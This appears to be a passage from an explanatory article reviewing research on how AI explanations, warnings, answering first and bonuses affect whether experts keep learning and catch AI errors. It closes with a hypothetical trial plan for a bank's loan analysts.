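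A bank could try the third design by having its system point out that an applicant's statements show less income than he claims, without recommending a refusal. The analyst would have to work out what this means for the loan. But if the system pointed to debts he had already repaid, she might refuse him for a false reason even without seeing a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina did not test what happens when the AI is wrong.

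Their results also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to have people answer alone and then tell them whether they were right and why. People learned well this way in all three experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) concludes that AI explanations help people and AI work together mainly when people find out the correct answers. It cites a survey in which only 6 of 124 studies gave people this feedback. A hospital could send radiologists the biopsy results for patients they recalled, including the location of any tumour, although a bank can't find out whether applicants it turned away would have repaid.

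### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

An ordinary explanation gives the reasons for the AI's answer, while a contrastive explanation compares that answer with another one the person probably had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations help people learn even when the AI recommends an answer.

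Lay people chose the best of seven exercises for invented characters. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in its favour, including that it is low-intensity and often done in groups. According to the contrastive explanation, "many people" would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility.

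To generate these explanations, the researchers trained one model on an exercise scientist's choices and another on lay people's choices. The first model supplied the right answer, and the second supplied the wrong answer that lay people were most likely to choose. Software compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into a short text. When the researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, they had it recommend the lay people's likely wrong answer and compare it with an even less suitable exercise.

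The 628 participants chose exercises for 5 characters on their own, then for 14 with or without AI, then for 5 more on their own. The AI was right about 71% of the time. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| | Accuracy during the main task | Accuracy in the unaided test | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% | 58% |
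| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Own answer first, then contrastive explanation | 57% | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations scored 8 percentage points higher in the unaided test than people who had seen ordinary ones (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons), a difference of less than half a question out of five. Ordinary explanations gave no significant gain over having no AI, much as in the first nutrition experiment. So a recommendation doesn't always prevent learning, but its explanation may have to address what the person got wrong.

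It is less certain that the improvement came from predicting the mistake. Another group saw the AI's answer compared with a randomly chosen exercise, and scored 41%. The 6-point difference between this group and the one shown a likely mistake was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The comparison with the no-AI group is also somewhat biased in the AI's favour, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI. This matters less for the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, since the rule applied to both.

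Contrastive explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, both options in the explanation were wrong, so comparing them could not lead anyone to the right answer. A firm that adopts contrastive explanations should therefore also plant errors and measure how often its experts catch them.

The experiment compared two answers, but an organisation worried about false reasons may need to compare two reasons for the same answer. The bank's system could write: "Many analysts would refuse this loan because of the debts in the credit report. The applicant has repaid those. The problem is his income." This is a natural extension, but the experiment did not test it. The bank would also need a record of its analysts' usual mistakes, which it could get from the answers to its scoring key.

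### Answering before the advice appears

Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice is inexpensive and easy to explain. It at least gives the employer a record of what each person thought without help. In earlier research that Gajos and Mamykina cite, deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Xu and colleagues also found that physicians who diagnosed skin diseases before seeing the AI's answer deferred to it less.

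It has a weaker record of helping people learn. In the second nutrition experiment, it had no benefit over feedback alone. In the exercise experiment, people who answered first did no better in the unaided test than people who saw ordinary explanations, and they followed wrong advice just as often. They also felt less competent and less in control than people who saw the contrastive explanation before choosing. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people are especially persuaded by an explanation of why their own choice is worse than the AI's, even when the AI is wrong.

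People can also miss what an AI's explanation says. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, though they had not set out to study it. They asked 283 lay people to predict whether university students would drop out. Each person answered, saw the AI's prediction, usually with an explanation, and gave a final answer. In part of the study, the researchers tested people by hiding an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the explanations. Of the people who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

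The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, which was also the easiest in the set. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They apparently saw little point in reading an argument for something they already believed. They were not simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's predictions.

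Experts who skim an AI's explanation when it agrees with their decision could keep believing a false reason. Suppose an analyst decides to refuse a loan because of debts the applicant has already repaid, and the AI also recommends refusal but correctly explains that the applicant's income is too low. Reading the explanation closely would correct her mistake, but she is unlikely to do so because the AI agrees with her decision.

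An analyst could record her reason as well as her decision. The system could then alert her if her reason differs from its own, even when the decisions match. None of these experiments tested such an alert, and it would depend on the system interpreting her reason correctly.

Answering first can also make people stubborn. In an exploratory analysis, Spillner and colleagues found that each doubling of the time someone spent on their first answer was associated with 18% lower odds of switching when the AI disagreed. Overall, people switched in 48% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them.

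### When explanations helped people catch mistakes

Explanations can be useful even when the AI also recommends an answer, although the research so far might suggest otherwise. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example. The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and some of the explanations, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong.

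| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted correct advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with the AI's explanations did better both when it was right and when it was wrong. They were the only group to beat the AI, which would have scored 60% alone. The last column counts only students who rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, so it is stricter than a catch rate.

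Khanna and colleagues found that explanations made medical students' decisions worse when the AI was wrong. LSAT questions may differ because they contain everything needed to judge an argument. A student can find the flaw in the AI's reasoning by comparing it with the question, while a medical student who doesn't know a disease well can't check an explanation of it in the same way. Cohen and colleagues also point out that both the LSAT questions and the explanations are verbal, so the explanations can lay out the logic directly.

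They got a different result with visual puzzles. Among 100 students, those who saw the AI's explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only its answers. In a smaller study, 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. But the explanation made them more confident.

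The LSAT result comes from only 20 students per group, but the advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on correcting wrong advice is less clear, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both measures, and one of them may be a copying error. Nobody tested the students without AI afterwards, so they may have judged each explanation well without becoming better at logic. Still, a law firm has some reason to keep explanations if its staff can check every step against a contract. A radiology department might not have the same reason.

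### Giving a warning instead of an answer

An AI can also direct an expert's attention and leave the decision to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with recommending a move in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 players with master titles. In some full games, the AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only warned them that the moment was critical. They also played full games without help.

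Both a recommended move and a warning led to better results than no help. The recommended move improved the immediate decision more, but on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes, took longer and struggled to regain their rhythm. After a warning, they thought for longer and played better on later moves. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from a warning alone, while novices got less and often needed more explicit help.

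Poulidis and colleagues think that a recommended move interrupts players' thinking and leaves them unprepared for what comes next. But Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the best move in theory depends on equally good moves afterwards, which a human may not find. The recommended moves could therefore have led players into positions too difficult for them, even if they were thinking as hard as before. This explanation suggests a different remedy, since a program could recommend a slightly weaker move that a human can follow up.

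An engineering firm could have its system mark a beam "check the load" instead of "too weak". The engineer would then have to work out what is wrong, which she probably can if she knows the work. A trainee might also need to be told the answer. Warnings take time to act on, so they suit a design review better than an emergency, such as Poulidis and colleagues' example of a pilot who must change course at once to avoid a collision. Engineers might also stop checking beams that carry no warning, so the firm should put some of the errors it plants in those beams.

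A chatbot can withhold the answer too. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) includes instructions for an assistant that guides students towards a solution but doesn't reveal it, even if they ask, unless their message contains a special code. Letting people decide when to get help may not work. In INSEAD Knowledge, researchers report that students relied on AI too much even though they knew they were doing it. They recommend that the system decide when to help.

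### Paying people to think

People may accept an AI's answer because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. Suppose a correct decision earns someone a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. A rational person accepts the AI's advice whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ/(γ + β).

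If an analyst earns £6 for a correct answer, loses £4 for a wrong one and would pay £1 to avoid the effort of working out the answer herself, the last term is 0.1. She will then accept advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time even if she would be right 85% of the time on her own. A bonus of about £1.18 for each correct answer she works out alone would cancel this effect, because her 85% chance of earning it makes it worth £1 on average.

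The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 lay people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, people could accept the AI's answer or identify it themselves.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI was unsure |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
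| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus encouraged some people to choose to "solve" a photograph and then enter the AI's answer to collect the extra money, as several admitted in their comments. A bank that paid its analysts for every independent decision would probably get many copied decisions labelled as independent.

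The targeted bonus looks better, especially on photographs where people usually beat the AI, though the evidence for this gain is weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. An effect of the reported size (d = 0.25) in groups of 60 would give a p-value of about 0.17 in an ordinary test. But people also accepted the AI's answer less often, and that drop is much too large to be chance.

The targeted bonus also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct photographs per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer who needs every case done would have to pay for the extra time. The bonus rewarded correct answers, so it gave people no incentive to care whether their reasoning was sound. A bank could instead reward high scores on its scoring key, but the researchers did not test that scheme.

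### Working in small steps and defending the result

Two other remedies have been proposed, but no trial has shown that they work. The first is to make people work with the AI in small steps. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, professionals who made more of the decisions themselves understood more but finished less. They chose how to work, however, so these differences may have other causes.

A loan analyst could work with an AI agent in small steps instead of asking it to assess the whole application at once. She would ask it to collect the evidence about income, then decide for herself which figure to believe and write down why. She would ask about debts only after that, and then about repayments. If the agent relied on the wrong debts, she would see this while the letters about them were in front of her. To find out whether this preserves understanding, a trial would have to randomly assign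 some analysts to work this way and later test everyone without AI.

The other proposal is a short oral defence of finished work, like a thesis defence. A manager picks a file at random from all completed files, including those where the decision was correct. Two colleagues read it and question the analyst for 15 minutes. She can look at the file but not use the AI. The colleagues ask the kinds of questions in the scoring key, and also ask which parts of the file she accepted because the AI is usually right.

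If each of 24 analysts gave one defence per quarter, the meetings would take 18 hours of staff time, plus the time to read the files. The questioners can follow up a vague answer, which isn't possible in a written test. But as with written answers, an analyst may impress them by being fluent, or work out the reason only when asked. Analysts who know any file could come up may also read their files more carefully, which could be the main benefit.

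### A plan for one team

The remedies differ enough in cost and evidence that an organisation should choose one for a particular problem and test it on its own staff.

| Change | Main evidence on understanding | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Lay people learned more | Nobody tested it with wrong explanations |
| Contrastive explanation | Lay people did better in an unaided test | Needs a record of common mistakes |
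| Answering first | No clear gain for lay people | An extra step, and possible stubbornness |
| Warning | Chess players did better on later moves | Smaller immediate benefit than a recommendation |
| Targeted bonus | Not measured | Slower work and more mental effort |
| Small steps | Correlation among 20 professionals | Less finished work |
| Oral defence | No trial | Colleagues' time |

Suppose a bank has 24 loan analysts who often refuse the right applicants for the wrong reasons. It decides to try explanations without recommendations. A supervisor still sees the AI's recommendation and reviews any case where the analyst disagrees with it, so the bank doesn't lose the benefit of good advice. The plan could run like this:

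1. Every analyst decides four old applications without AI and answers the scoring key's four questions about each. Two raters score the answers, and each analyst gets an average out of 8. The bank also records how long an ordinary application takes and how many decisions senior analysts later correct.
2. The bank picks 12 analysts at random. For eight weeks, they see the AI's evidence but not its recommendation. The other 12 work as before.
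3. Everyone takes the test again with four new applications. Half of each group had these applications in the first test and now gets the other set, so an easier set can't look like an improvement.
4. The bank applies a rule that it wrote down before the first test.

The rule might be to keep the change if the first group's score rises by at least 1 point more than the other group's, the time per application rises by no more than 20%, and senior analysts do not have to correct more decisions. If any condition fails, the bank drops the change and tries another. Without such a rule, a manager who has spent months on a new design may find a reason to keep it. The analysts' own opinions are a poor substitute for the test, because Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned.

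The results might look like this:

| | Changed group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding score before | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Understanding score after | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Minutes per application before | 15 | 15 |
| Minutes per application after | 17 | 15 |
| Decisions corrected, before and after | 6% and 6% | 6% and 6% |

The group that changed how it worked improved by 1.6 points. The other group improved by 0.4, perhaps because its members had seen similar questions before. Applications take 13% longer with the change, but the bank keeps it because of the 1.2-point difference.

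With only 12 people in each group, this could still be luck. If individual improvements have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true benefit could be anywhere from about zero to 2.5 points. A change with no effect would reach the 1-point threshold about one time in twenty, and one with a true benefit of 1.5 points would reach it about four times in five. The bank can get more evidence by giving the second group the same change for eight weeks and retesting them. It should also retest both groups after six months, because the nutrition and exercise experiments measured learning only on the same day.
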